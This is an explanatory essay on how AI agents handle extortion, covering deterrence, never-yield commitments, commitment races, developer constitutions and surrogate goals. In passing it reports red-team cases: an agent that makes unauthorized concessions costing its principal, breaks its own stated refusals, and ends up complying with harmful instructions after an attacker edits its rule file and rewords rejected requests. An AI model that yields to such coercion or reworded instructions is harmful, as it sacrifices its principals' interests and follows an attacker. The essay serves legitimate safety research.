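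Alex said that Ash was harming him and that only a further concession would stop it. This wasn't extortion in the strict sense, because he never said that he would harm Ash or Chris. Shapira and colleagues think this worked because the model was trained to be helpful and to respond to distress. That is plausible, but a single conversation can't test it. If they are right, a threatener could do better by presenting itself as the injured party than by saying what it will do if the agent refuses.

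The first concession was reasonable, but the later ones were mistakes because Chris lost the use of his agent and got nothing in return. Ash could have avoided these mistakes by asking Chris. Referring a demand to the principal does little against someone committed to carrying out a threat, but here refusing would have led, at worst, to more complaints.

Ash also couldn't make a credible commitment. It announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but then replied whenever someone new addressed it. It had no way to block messages or stop processing them. An agent that has to read and answer everything can't follow Schelling's advice to be hard to reach, even if it says it won't negotiate.

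A researcher emailed two other agents in the experiment, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over his accounts. Both rejected the story, but their reasoning was poor. They checked it by asking the account that the message said was compromised, then reassured each other. Doug and Mira may have done better than Ash because they ran on a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, or because they faced a different kind of pressure. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and didn't try to measure how often they happen.

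### Measuring deterrence

None of these experiments let a threatener study its target's policy before deciding whether to make a threat. In the scheduling runs, the researchers instructed the first assistant to apply pressure no matter whom it was facing. In the scenarios about the restaurant and other businesses, the threat was already written into the text. Such tests can measure whether models yield to threats, but not whether a policy of refusing deters them, which is an updateless agent's reason for refusing.

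The difference can reverse a ranking. In the running example, refusing is the better policy only if refusers receive less than a tenth as many threats as payers. If every agent in a test receives the same threats, the agent that always pays loses the least. A developer who used such a test to choose between models would pick the one that attracts the most threats after release, and training an agent against fixed scripts has the same problem.

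The scheduling results give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Threateners score about 0.5 against any of the three targets when they negotiate fairly. When they coerce, they score about 0.79 against Gemma and 0.73 against GPT-5.4 mini, but only about 0.14 against Claude Sonnet 4.6, because nearly all of those runs end with no meeting. Threateners who knew these figures and could choose their approach would therefore coerce the first two and negotiate fairly with the third. If they met the three equally often, they would average about 0.68, compared with the 0.544 they got by coercing everyone.

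Claude Sonnet 4.6 had by far the most failed negotiations in the experiment, which made it look like the worst performer, but it would be the best if threateners chose their targets. It would then have almost no failed negotiations, and its principals would usually get the slot that suited both sides. The principals of the other two models would still lose their afternoons. This calculation uses only measured results, but it assumes that threateners learn the figures and that the targets behave the same way when the threatener has a choice. The doubt about whether the targets were yielding to threats or to stubbornness also applies here.

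An experiment could check this directly. The threatener would first see a record of the target's past responses, or practise on a copy of it. It would then choose to threaten the target, negotiate fairly or look for someone else, and it would lose something whenever it carried out a threat. The researchers would add up each target's losses over all encounters, including those without a threat. They could also vary how much the threatener knew about the target, to find out how much it must know before refusing threats reduces the target's total losses.

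Some existing work partly tests how models respond to opponents that adapt to them. The models in Payne's crises chose when to threaten and remembered how their rival had behaved earlier in the game, though they couldn't examine that rival beforehand. Alex learned from each of Ash's concessions that a larger one might be available. Negev, another researcher in the same experiment, persuaded Ash to follow a set of written rules that he could secretly edit, and later added harmful instructions to them. Ash refused about half the time. Negev then reworded the instructions, sometimes using what Ash had said when it refused, and Ash eventually complied in every case. Negev used instructions rather than threats, but a threatener could search for a successful wording in the same way. A test that used only the first wording would have put Ash's yield rate at about half.

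## Would a commitment never to yield protect an agent?

A *never-yield commitment* binds an agent to refuse every demand backed by a threat. It protects the agent from threateners who know about it, believe it and make threats only when they expect to gain. It makes the agent worse off against anyone else. In the running example, where the demand is 10 and the harm is 100, an agent that refuses a committed threat loses 90 more than one that yields. The commitment is worth having only if it prevents enough threats to make up for such losses.

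### What the threatener has to believe

A threatener who has never heard of the commitment will act as if it didn't exist, and one who has heard of it may doubt it. Suppose the threatener believes the commitment is real with probability *b*, and expects the agent to pay if it isn't. A threatener who is committed to carrying out the threat then gains 10 if the agent pays and loses 5 if it doesn't, and so comes out ahead on average whenever *b* is below two-thirds. If carrying out the threat meant losing 90 instead, the threatener would not make the threat once *b* rose above 10%.

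Threateners who risk little are the hardest to convince that an agent will never pay. Announcing the commitment is weak evidence, because an agent that intends to pay can make the same announcement. A long record of refusals is better evidence, and so is an arrangement that leaves the agent with no means of paying.

### Threateners who ignore the agent's policy

Some threateners make threats whatever the agent's policy is. They may hate the principal, run a program that sends everyone the same message, or be paid per threat. A commitment also won't deter threateners who haven't heard of it or don't believe it.

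Let *u* be the share of these people among all the threateners who would threaten a payer, and suppose that the rest leave a refuser alone. A refuser then receives a fraction *u* of the threats that a payer would. As with threateners who predict badly, refusing is better only when *u* is below *d*/*h*, the demand divided by the harm. The limit is 10% in the running example and 0.1% in Mechanical Blackmail.

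Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, describe a game of Chicken with the same limit, in which a driver called Alice faces a predictor who knows her policy. A normal predictor swerves if Alice's policy is never to give way, and drives straight if her policy is to give way. A "crazy" predictor drives straight regardless. Alice loses 1 by giving way and 10 in a crash, so never giving way is the better policy only if the chance of meeting a crazy predictor is below one in ten.

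An updateless agent pays when the demand is small enough, whereas a never-yield agent always refuses. If 5% of threateners ignore the agent's policy and everyone asks for 4, the never-yield agent loses 5 on average and the updateless agent only 4. But the never-yield agent doesn't have to estimate *u* for every new kind of threat, and its estimates would often be wrong.

If an agent makes an exception and yields only to threats that would have been made whatever its policy, threateners who know this gain by disguising their threats as that kind. Yielding to a threat that really would have been made anyway doesn't encourage more of them, just as swerving to avoid a falling boulder doesn't cause more boulders to fall. But a threatener can send someone with no authority to negotiate, or start a program and walk away. Once started, the program in Mechanical Blackmail runs regardless of the target's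 policy, but the woman who wrote it would never have started it if she had expected a refusal. The agent therefore has to work out who set the threat in motion and what they expected, and guess when it can't tell. The more threateners disguise their threats, the more suspicious the agent should be of threats that do qualify for the exception, and the more often it will suffer harm it could have avoided by yielding.

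A successful commitment also looks useless in the agent's own records. If it deters everyone who can be deterred, every threat that still arrives comes from someone who ignores it. The records will then contain a series of refusals, each followed by harm, but not the threats that the commitment deterred. A developer who retrained the agent on those records would teach it to yield.

### Refusing alone

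Refusers can also suffer because other people give in. *Blackmail, continued*, a LessWrong post, gives the example of American prosecutors who pile up charges so that defendants will plead guilty to something smaller. This works only if prosecutors occasionally put someone who refuses a deal on trial and secure a very heavy sentence. A defendant who announces that they will refuse any such deal may only make themselves a likely choice for such a trial. The threats would stop if every defendant refused, but most defendants accept a deal.

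In the running example, a threatener who can't tell refusers from payers gains on average as long as more than a third of all targets pay. Refusers therefore protect themselves only once they make up at least two-thirds of the population. Below that level, they receive the same threats as everyone else and lose 100 each time. The threatener may not even need to commit in advance to carrying out its threats, since it loses 5 by punishing a refuser but gains 10 if that keeps just one other target paying.

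Several commenters on the post replied that refusers could make themselves recognisable. But if the threatener spares known refusers, agents that yield may conclude that they would be spared too, and start refusing. The threatener therefore also has to convince them that it can tell the difference. Another commenter thought that the typical prosecutor follows a simple script, threatening everyone and punishing anyone who doesn't plead guilty, whatever the defendant signals. Someone replied that prosecutors follow the script because it works, and would drop it if enough defendants refused. Both points seem right, because the institution responds to incentives, but far too slowly to help a current defendant.

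Commenters suggested that refusers could set up a common fund against blackmail, or that everyone could pay whichever target would lose least by refusing. Defendants as a group seem able to do something similar. One commenter had seen estimates that more than 90% of cases end in plea bargains, so the courts could not cope if everybody insisted on a trial. But each defendant does best by taking a deal while the others hold out.

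A Finnish doctor in the same discussion had better luck. Patients' relatives often threatened the doctor with formal complaints or bad publicity to get a fairly healthy grandfather into a nursing home ahead of the queue. The doctor had always refused and had suffered nothing worse than some badmouthing. This is one person's experience, and it may show only that the relatives were bluffing. The doctor believed such threats often work in the United States, where enough complaints have ended badly for doctors. The doctor also said that relatives sometimes demanded what was medically right anyway, so doing it looked like giving in. Any agent committed never to yield would have the same problem.

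Kidnapping for ransom raises the same difficulty. A government that never pays can deter kidnappers from taking its citizens only if the kidnappers can recognise them beforehand and could take someone else instead. If kidnappers seize the citizens of paying and non-paying countries equally often, the refusal to pay may not deter them, or they may not know their victims' nationality beforehand.

### The race to commit first

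A threatener can make a commitment too. If it binds itself before learning that the target has done so, both are stuck. The outcomes depend on who has bound themselves when they meet:

| | Target is free to pay | Target is bound to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener is free to back down | no threat: 0 each | no threat: 0 each |
| Threatener is bound to punish | threatener +10, target −10 | threatener −5, target −100 |

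A target's commitment helps it only if the threatener sees it in time. If neither side can see what the other has done, the target can only lose by binding itself. A target that tries to bind itself first loses nothing if it succeeds and 100 if it is too late, whereas a target that doesn't try loses 10, so trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%. The threatener has much less to lose. Binding itself without checking whether the target has done so first is worthwhile whenever it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the target is still free to pay.

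Daniel Kokotajlo named this kind of contest a *commitment race* in his 2019 essay *The Commitment Races problem*, which is about agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls such agents both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone who might give in and they give in to anyone who has already made a credible threat. Each agent therefore wants to commit first, so that the other has to adapt. An agent is first in this sense if the other knows about its commitment by the time the other makes its own, whether or not it committed earlier in time.

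In the worst case, two agents commit themselves without knowing of each other's commitments. This can happen even to agents that only want to resist bullying. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide to punish anyone who demands too much, but define a fair deal differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

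Suppose agents A and B must divide 10, and B has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives A 6.67 and B 3.33, because the most A could gain is twice the most B could gain. If B commits to the Nash solution and A to Kalai–Smorodinsky, their demands add up to 11.67. Each will treat the other as a bully, even though both are asking only for what their own standard says is fair.

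More thought would help agents avoid this, but each has a reason to stop thinking early, because others can commit themselves while it is still learning and leave it to adapt. Kokotajlo fears that AI systems will make their most important commitments when they know least.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that costly fights over threats are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AI system can bind itself more firmly than a person, by changing its own code, and can more easily prove that it has done so. It may also be harder to retaliate against and less worried about its reputation. But it seems to me that easier proof could also prevent fights, since a target that can easily prove its commitment is more likely to deter the threatener before the threatener binds itself. Kokotajlo wasn't certain that commitment races would be a big problem.

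A waiting period is one possible remedy. Each side would announce a commitment that became binding only after a delay, and could withdraw it during that time after seeing the others' announcements. This would prevent some accidental collisions like the one between A and B. But the parties could start a new race over what to do when the period ends, and a threatener who expects to win the original race has little reason to take part.

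### Why updatelessness doesn't decide who gives way

An updateless agent, whether target or threatener, doesn't need to race to commit in the ordinary sense, because it already behaves as it would have bound itself to behave. An updateless target may decide to refuse because it expects threateners to study its policy and adapt, while an updateless threatener may decide to make the threat and always carry it out because it expects the same of targets. Each has chosen the best policy given its beliefs about the other, but when they meet, the threat is carried out, and the threatener loses 5 and the target loses 100.

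A target that finds out about the threatener before choosing can avoid the loss of 100 by paying, but a threatener who knows the target will do this has good reason to bind itself. Refusing to look prevents anyone from influencing the target in this way, but the target may still face a threatener who is already bound. Learning everything and then ignoring whatever would have been better left unknown doesn't help, because the target would use what it had learned to decide what to ignore, which would give the threatener influence over it again.

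How an updateless agent behaves therefore depends heavily on what it believed when it stopped updating. It refuses if it thought that most threateners would back down, but it might give in if it thought that many would not. Functional decision theory (FDT) has the same gap, because an FDT agent must start with beliefs about how its decision affects other people's decisions.

Macé and colleagues study what an agent should do when its starting beliefs left out a possibility. Suppose Alice has never considered that a predictor might be crazy. She plans never to give way, then is surprised to see the other car coming straight at her. A "closed-minded" Alice sticks to her plan, while an "open-minded" Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had she thought of them, and follows the policy that would have been best given that probability. She swerves if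 the probability is above one in ten.

The open-minded policy avoids some disastrous crashes, but a normal predictor can exploit it. He foresees that if he drives straight at Alice, she will think of crazy predictors and swerve, so he drives straight. He would have swerved for a closed-minded Alice. Macé and colleagues show that no approach can always be optimal by the agent's improved beliefs and also always avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer the open-minded policy, even though it is sometimes exploited, because Alice would have chosen to swerve anyway if she had known about crazy predictors all along.

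Critics argue that the commitment race would start again, with threateners competing to do something outrageous enough to change what the target thinks it should have believed. Defenders reply that threateners can only make the target aware of possibilities it would have wanted to know about. This improves on ordinary updating, where a single credible threat is enough to make a CDT agent give in, but it doesn't help much if the possibility the threatener raises is common enough to justify giving in.

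Factors outside decision theory may favour one side. Targets share an interest in ending threats and could cooperate to refuse them, but a target usually has more to lose than the threatener if neither side yields. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing and overconfident. This gives developers a reason not to rely on an agent's intelligence to get it out of a commitment race.

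### Yielding just rarely enough

A target can deter threats without refusing all of them. It only has to yield rarely enough that making threats doesn't pay.

The ultimatum game illustrates the idea. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. Suppose the responder thinks an even split is fair. If the proposer offers $4 and keeps $6, the responder accepts with probability just under five in six. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so offering $5 would have been better. The responder still gets $4 most of the time, whereas one who rejected every unfair offer would get nothing.

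With threats, let *c* be what it costs the threatener to carry one out and *y* the probability that the target yields. A threat gains *yd* − (1 − *y*)*c* on average, which is not above zero as long as

*y* ≤ *c*/(*c* + *d*).

The target yields with a probability just below this limit. With *c* = 5 and *d* = 10, the limit is one third. If a threat does arrive, the target's expected loss is 10/3 + 200/3 = 70, compared with 100 for a target that never yields. If the threatener would instead lose 90 by carrying out the threat, the limit rises to 0.9 and the target's expected loss falls to 9 + 10 = 19.

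Threateners who respond to incentives leave the target alone under either policy. The gain comes entirely from those who make threats regardless. The table shows the average loss for each threat that an always-yielding agent would have received:

| Share of threateners who ignore the policy | Always yield | Never yield | Yield sometimes, *c* = 5 | Yield sometimes, *c* = 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
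| 5% | 10 | 5 | 3.5 | 0.95 |
| 20% | 10 | 20 | 14 | 3.8 |

Yielding sometimes is better than always yielding when *u* is below (*c* + *d*)/(*c* + *h*). In the running example, this raises the limit on *u* from 10% to only about 14%, but with *c* = 90 the limit rises to about 53%. The rule therefore helps most when a refusal would hurt both sides badly, as a crash does in Chicken. When carrying out a threat barely hurts the threatener, as with automated ransomware, the target can hardly ever yield, so the rule is almost the same as a commitment never to yield.

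The target also has to know the threatener's costs. Suppose it believes that *c* is 90 and yields nine times in ten, but *c* is actually 5. Each threat then earns the threatener 8.5 on average. Threateners therefore have a reason to exaggerate their cost of punishing a refusal. A target that knows nothing about these costs can't safely yield to threats, but it would surely want to get out of the way of an actual boulder, so it again has to work out where the threat came from.

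The rule also stops protecting the responder in the ultimatum game if the proposer can make a second offer. The proposer could start by offering $1, which the responder accepts with a probability just under five in nine, and offer an even split if the responder refuses. The proposer would average about $7.20. The responder could refuse to consider any second offer, but would then lose deals when the other side had a good reason to improve its terms, such as new information about what the goods are worth. With threats, the target would need to make one random choice for the whole dispute, however many times the threatener asks.

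The rule also leaves open the problem of who adapts to whom, because it assumes that threateners respond to the target's probability of yielding. A threatener can commit to making threats regardless of that probability, hoping that targets will learn to yield more often. When critics asked whether the rule could be derived from a formal version of updateless or functional decision theory, a supporter of those theories could only say that he would be surprised if the theories favoured something better.

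Random refusal may also be hard to defend when an agent acts for a principal. A company that loses 100 because of an unlucky number probably won't be satisfied that the odds were right, and when lives are at risk the public would call it gambling. AI agents do have a technical advantage over people, because a threatener can estimate a model's yield rate by testing a copy. But the choice would have to come from a random number that the threatener can't influence. If it depends on the model's reaction to the message, a threatener can search for wording that makes the model yield almost every time.

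### Do developers' written rules work as commitments?

Some developers publish rules for how their models should behave, and threateners can read them. Anthropic, for example, announced *Claude’s Constitution* in January 2026. This long document describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training.

The constitution contains the basic argument for a never-yield commitment. Anthropic generally prefers to give Claude good judgement instead of strict rules, but thinks firm rules make sense in some cases, such as when "the absence of firm commitments would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". Extortion fits that description well, because an agent that weighs each threat on its merits gives people a reason to threaten it.

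Anthropic sets "hard constraints" on what Claude may do, such as never giving significant help with a bioweapons attack. Claude is supposed to keep to these even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise. Against a threatener who demands such help, this works like a commitment never to yield. But Claude would refuse because of what the threatener wants, and would refuse the same request if it came without a threat. A demand for 10 from a company's budget is different, because purchasing agents ordinarily pay money.

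The constitution covers cases where Claude negotiates for one person with an AI agent, possibly another copy of Claude, acting for someone else. Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. It doesn't have to follow the other agent's instructions, and can treat that agent with suspicion if it turns out to be hostile. Claude should also treat instructions in emails or documents as information, not commands.

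Under these rules, a threatener has no authority over Claude, which would help against some of the pressure that researchers put on the agents in *Agents of Chaos*. But the rules don't determine whether Claude should pay. A message that threatens a loss of 100 is still information, and an agent that cares about its principal could reasonably conclude that paying 10 is the best way to help. Claude is also supposed to consider the interests of other people and society, which might count against a payment that encourages more threats. Under the guidance on negotiation, Claude has to weigh these considerations itself, and a threatener can try to influence how it does so.

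Anthropic's reasons for preferring judgement also apply to a strict rule against paying. The company believes that training Claude to follow even a narrow rule can change its broader character. For example, a rule always to recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional topic might teach Claude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Similarly, a model trained to let its user lose 100 on principle might become less concerned about its users in general. Training for refusal need not carry this risk if the model can also be taught the reasons for the rule, as Anthropic tries to do with its other rules.

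The constitution has limits as a credible commitment. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match it, expects to change it in important ways, and trains some specialised models that it doesn't fully cover. Anthropic may also never widely publish some of the more specific guidelines it uses in training. A sensible threatener would therefore put more weight on how a model behaves when tested, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's stubbornness in the scheduling negotiations probably deters threats better than any sentence in the constitution.

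The constitution also gives principals considerable control. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does by default, so a company could presumably tell its purchasing agent never to pay when threatened. Users have the right to decide matters within their own lives, and Claude can object to how a user wants something done but should normally go along with it. A user who is being blackmailed and wants to pay therefore seems to have a strong claim to Claude's help, regardless of the effect on later victims. This means an agent's commitment protects its principal only as long as the principal is also willing to refuse.

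## How would surrogate goals make threats less harmful?

An agent that has committed never to yield to threats still suffers the full harm when someone carries one out. A principal can remove that harm by giving its agent a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal for threateners to target instead of something the principal cares about.

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently came up with a similar idea. In Baumann's post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Alice wants money but cares more about staying alive, so Bob can demand her money by threatening to kill her. Alice then changes her goals so that she cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across,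 and Bob can demand her money by threatening to make one instead. If she refuses and he carries out that threat, he makes a sphere and she stays alive.

Few people could acquire such a goal at will, but a developer might be able to build one into an AI agent. Oesterheld and colleagues chose a simpler event, the threatener burning its own money. A company would make its agent care as much about a rival burning $100 as about the rival spending $100 on adverts attacking the company.

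In the running example, suppose the agent yields to either kind of threat with probability 0.8. The threatener can make the *default threat*, which would harm the target by 100 and cost the threatener 5 to carry out, or the *surrogate threat*, which is to burn 5 of its own money.

| | Threatener's average gain | Target's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Default threat | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 |
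| Surrogate threat | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

The target loses the remaining 8 by yielding, which it does as often as before. Baumann acknowledges that threateners still take resources from the target and may become more powerful by doing so. If *y* is the probability of yielding, the surrogate goal reduces the target's expected loss by 100(1 − *y*) per threat, so it helps most when the target often refuses and doesn't help a target that always yields.

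### Choosing the harmless event

The agent should care about the surrogate event when someone threatens to cause it, and hardly ever otherwise. Baumann's platinum sphere is so specific because an agent that cared about platinum in general would waste its principal's resources on it. He also considers a goal that applies only when someone makes a threat, but the agent would then have to distinguish threats from trade, which is difficult.

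The surrogate goal also shouldn't overlap with the real ones. If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murders, a threat to kill her would target both that goal and her real goal of staying alive. Even with the sphere, a threatener who wanted a stronger threat might threaten to make the sphere and kill her as well. Baumann suggests that Alice should mind bigger spheres more, so that such a threatener can threaten to make a bigger one instead of threatening her life.

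Ideally, the surrogate threat is exactly as attractive to threateners as the default threat. If it is less attractive, threateners may punish Alice for adopting the goal by targeting what she really cares about. If it is more attractive, perhaps because death threats are illegal and making platinum spheres isn't, she will lose more money to extortion. The balance can also change, for instance if better mining makes platinum cheap. Threatening to burn money seems a better surrogate, since its cost to the threatener is easier to compare with that of a default threat.

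Surrogate goals also work less well when several people share the real goal. Alice's relatives, for example, want her to live too. If each family member adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat to make Alice's sphere puts pressure only on Alice, so someone who wants to pressure the whole family still has a reason to threaten her life. Baumann thinks agents would need a common scheme for matching real goals to surrogate ones, but he doesn't know how they would agree on it.

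### Improving on an outcome nobody can predict

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalised the idea to parties who send representatives, such as diplomats or AI agents, to bargain for them. These parties, called principals, trust their representatives to bargain well but can't predict what they will do. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the representatives' instructions that is certain to leave every principal at least as well off as the original instructions would have.

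In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each chooses whether to demand the desert or give way, and whether to raise an army.

| | Both have armies | Neither has an army |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3 each (war) | 1 each |
| One demands it | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | 2 for that country, 0 for the other |
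| Neither demands it | 1 each | 1 each |

If only one country has an army, it gains 5 and the other loses 5, so both raise armies and risk a war. Suppose the two parliaments tell their representatives to do without armies and to treat conflicting demands for the desert as being as bad as war. Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other's. The representatives then face the same payoffs as before. If they would have ended up at war, they now both demand the desert without armies, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. All the other outcomes are worth the same as before.

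In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the parliaments can see that they can't lose by the change even if they don't know how likely war was.

This argument needs two assumptions about the representatives. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing the worse option wouldn't change how they bargain. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption is more doubtful for people and language models, which may respond to how a game is described as well as to its payoffs. For example, a diplomat who knows that no army backs a demand may find it hard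 to treat a clash of demands as a war.

Ordinary compromises need much more agreement. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes a game of Chicken between two drivers. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If they crash, each loses 9. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 3 on average. But if each is confident that the other will swerve, both expect 5 and reject the coin toss. They might also pretend to be confident to get a better deal.

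A surrogate goal avoids this argument. The target may expect to yield 30% of the time while the threatener expects it to yield 90% of the time, and they may disagree about whether demanding 10 is outrageous. The target still avoids a loss of 100 each time the threatener would have carried out a default threat, and the threatener's gains and losses stay the same.

The parties may still disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to adopt. Suppose another set of instructions made a clash of demands end with Aliceland peacefully annexing the desert. Aliceland would prefer those instructions, but Bobbesia wouldn't. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a country can accept whichever improvement the other insists on, because even the less favourable one removes the risk of war.

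Sauerberg and Oesterheld looked for safe Pareto improvements in randomly generated two-player games, using 50,000 games for each size from three to nine options per player. Letting the players pay each other made improvements more common and more valuable, but it also tended to make the choice between them more contentious, since payments let one player gain at the other's expense. Random games don't resemble extortion much, so we can't infer much from these results about how often safe Pareto improvements exist for threats.

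### Agents that can read each other's programs

Someone who offers to make conflict less damaging may worry that the other side will exploit the offer. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies when each party would accept a safe Pareto improvement out of self-interest. In its model, each principal submits a program that can read the other's code before acting.

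In one example, two principals want to meet, and each submits a program to choose a time slot. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second slot is the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the programs choose different slots, the principals don't meet and both get 0. This can happen when each principal expects the other's program to give way to a firm demand, and so submits a program that always insists on the principal's own favourite slot.

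A *renegotiation program* works out what would happen if both sides followed their original plans. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, such as the third slot, they adopt it. Otherwise each follows its original plan. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a principal can always add some form of renegotiation to its program without lowering its own expected payoff, provided it is certain that others won't treat it more harshly for doing so.

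Two programs might still propose different improvements, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program offer a whole set of outcomes, which can depend on the other program. Principals can then guarantee themselves at least their lowest payoff among the *efficient* outcomes, those where neither side could do better without the other doing worse. In the scheduling example, each is guaranteed at least 1. In the running example, the target would lose at most 10, the same as if it yielded, and the threatener would at least break even. The threatener has no reason to bargain harder to reach this fallback, because it would do at least as well if the target surrendered completely.

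The proof assumes that programs can read each other's code exactly and that principals submit them at the same time. It also assumes that each principal is certain its extra offers won't lead the others to withdraw offers it would have liked. Language models fit the first assumption badly, because even someone who has a model's parameters can't simply read off how it will respond to a threat. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that others can verify afterwards, which may be more realistic for companies that deal with each other repeatedly or can go to court.

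### Would threateners switch to the surrogate threat?

A threatener will use the surrogate threat only if it believes the agent really has the surrogate goal. Baumann points out that once Alice has the goal, she has good reason to hide it, because anyone who learns about it can threaten her with a sphere. Announcing the change before making it is therefore easier. A developer could also give an agent the goal from the start and let threateners use simulations to check that the agent has it.

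In a second post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann describes a conflict between making the surrogate goal credible and keeping it from interfering with the agent's work for its principal. People usually infer what someone wants from what they do, so observers will doubt that the agent has a surrogate goal if it never tries to protect it. But any effort to protect it wastes the principal's resources. Testing a copy of the agent might avoid this, since a threatener could compare how often the copy yields to each kind of threat.

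In the running example, even slight doubt that the surrogate goal is real makes the threatener prefer the default threat. Suppose the threatener believes with probability *b* that the goal is real, and expects the agent to ignore surrogate threats if it isn't. The surrogate threat is then worth 12*b* − 5 to the threatener on average, while the default threat is worth 7. The two are equal only if *b* is 1, and even then the threatener is indifferent and may keep making default threats.

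Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent somewhat less likely to yield to default threats. If *b* is 0.95, the surrogate threat is worth 6.4 to the threatener, who prefers it once the agent yields to default threats less than 76% of the time. But some threateners won't know about the surrogate goal or won't understand it, and they will still make default threats. At a yield rate of 76%, the target loses an average of 31.6 from each of those threats, up from 28. Each threat that does switch reduces the target's loss by 20, so the change is still worthwhile unless more than about 85% of threats come from people who ignore the surrogate goal.

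The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda includes another option, which is to let threateners use a surrogate threat that costs them less. Suppose burning 1 worked as well on the agent as a default threat that costs 5. The threatener would then prefer the surrogate threat whenever *b* was above about 0.91. But this would make extortion more attractive, because a threat would then be profitable on average if the agent yielded more than one time in eleven, instead of one in three.

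Threateners may also know more than the agent does about how much they would lose by carrying out a threat. One who already owns the equipment needed to do the harm might lose only 2 by carrying out a default threat. That threat would then be worth 7.6 to it, so it would prefer it to burning 5. The agent can deflect such threateners by accepting a surrogate threat that involves burning less, but it can't tell who they are, so it has to accept the same threat from everyone. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem and includes damage to the threatener's reputation among the hidden losses.

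### Would harmless failures attract more threats?

When the agent refuses a surrogate threat, the target is unharmed but the threatener still loses 5. As long as the agent yields as often as before, threats are no more profitable, so there is no obvious reason for them to become more common. If surrogate threats are slightly easier or safer to make than default threats, there will probably be more of them. For a target that yields 80% of the time, the average loss per threat falls from 28 to 8, so the number of threats would have to rise to three and a half times its previous level to cancel the benefit. For a target that yields 99% of the time, the average loss only falls from 10.9 to 9.9, so a rise of just over 10% would cancel it.

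The Center on Long-Term Risk is more concerned that people will bargain harder if they expect conflict to be harmless, much as insured people may take more risks. For example, a principal might train its agent to refuse more often because refusing no longer hurts. The threatener would then do worse and could go back to threatening real harm. To prevent this, each side needs some assurance that the other's demands haven't risen.

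The Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two standards. Under *participation independence*, an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side refused to take part in the safe Pareto improvement. Under *foreknowledge independence*, it makes the same demands as it would if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would refuse. Suppose an agent demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded 50% if it had known beforehand that the other side would refuse. That agent meets the first standard but fails the second. Researchers disagree about whether the second is necessary.

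### The order of commitments

A principal that fixes its agent's demands before giving it a surrogate goal has little reason to keep those demands moderate, because it knows the surrogate goal will make refusals harmless. If the agent instead gets the surrogate goal first and then chooses its own demands, it still has something to lose, because it really cares whether the threatener burns money. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore says that surrogate goals arguably work only if they come before any other bargaining commitments. That may be difficult in a commitment race.

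Baumann gives another reason for putting surrogate goals first. Threateners may want to punish an agent for committing never to yield, to discourage others from making the same commitment. If the agent already has a surrogate goal, they can punish it by making spheres or burning money instead of hurting its principal.

But a target that can bind itself before any threats arrive might prefer to skip the surrogate goal. If every threatener believed a never-yield commitment and responded to it, the target would lose nothing, whereas with the surrogate goal it loses 8 on average each time someone threatens it. Oesterheld calls the general problem a gap in the justification for safe Pareto improvements, which improve on how the parties would have bargained by default but may be worse for a party than some other strategy. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that other parties may already have committed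 themselves to resist any manoeuvre that leaves them worse off, or may want a reputation for resisting coercion. They have much less reason to resist a change that leaves them no worse off. This is a good reason to consider surrogate goals when threateners are hard to deter, but it doesn't show that surrogate goals are better than refusing when deterrence would work.

### What the Center on Long-Term Risk wants from developers

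The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, which DiGiovanni published in April 2026, is mainly about keeping safe Pareto improvements possible. The organisation expects advanced AI systems to use these improvements by default, but isn't confident enough to rely on that, given how destructive conflicts between such systems could be. Its main worry is that AI systems or people will make hasty commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements.

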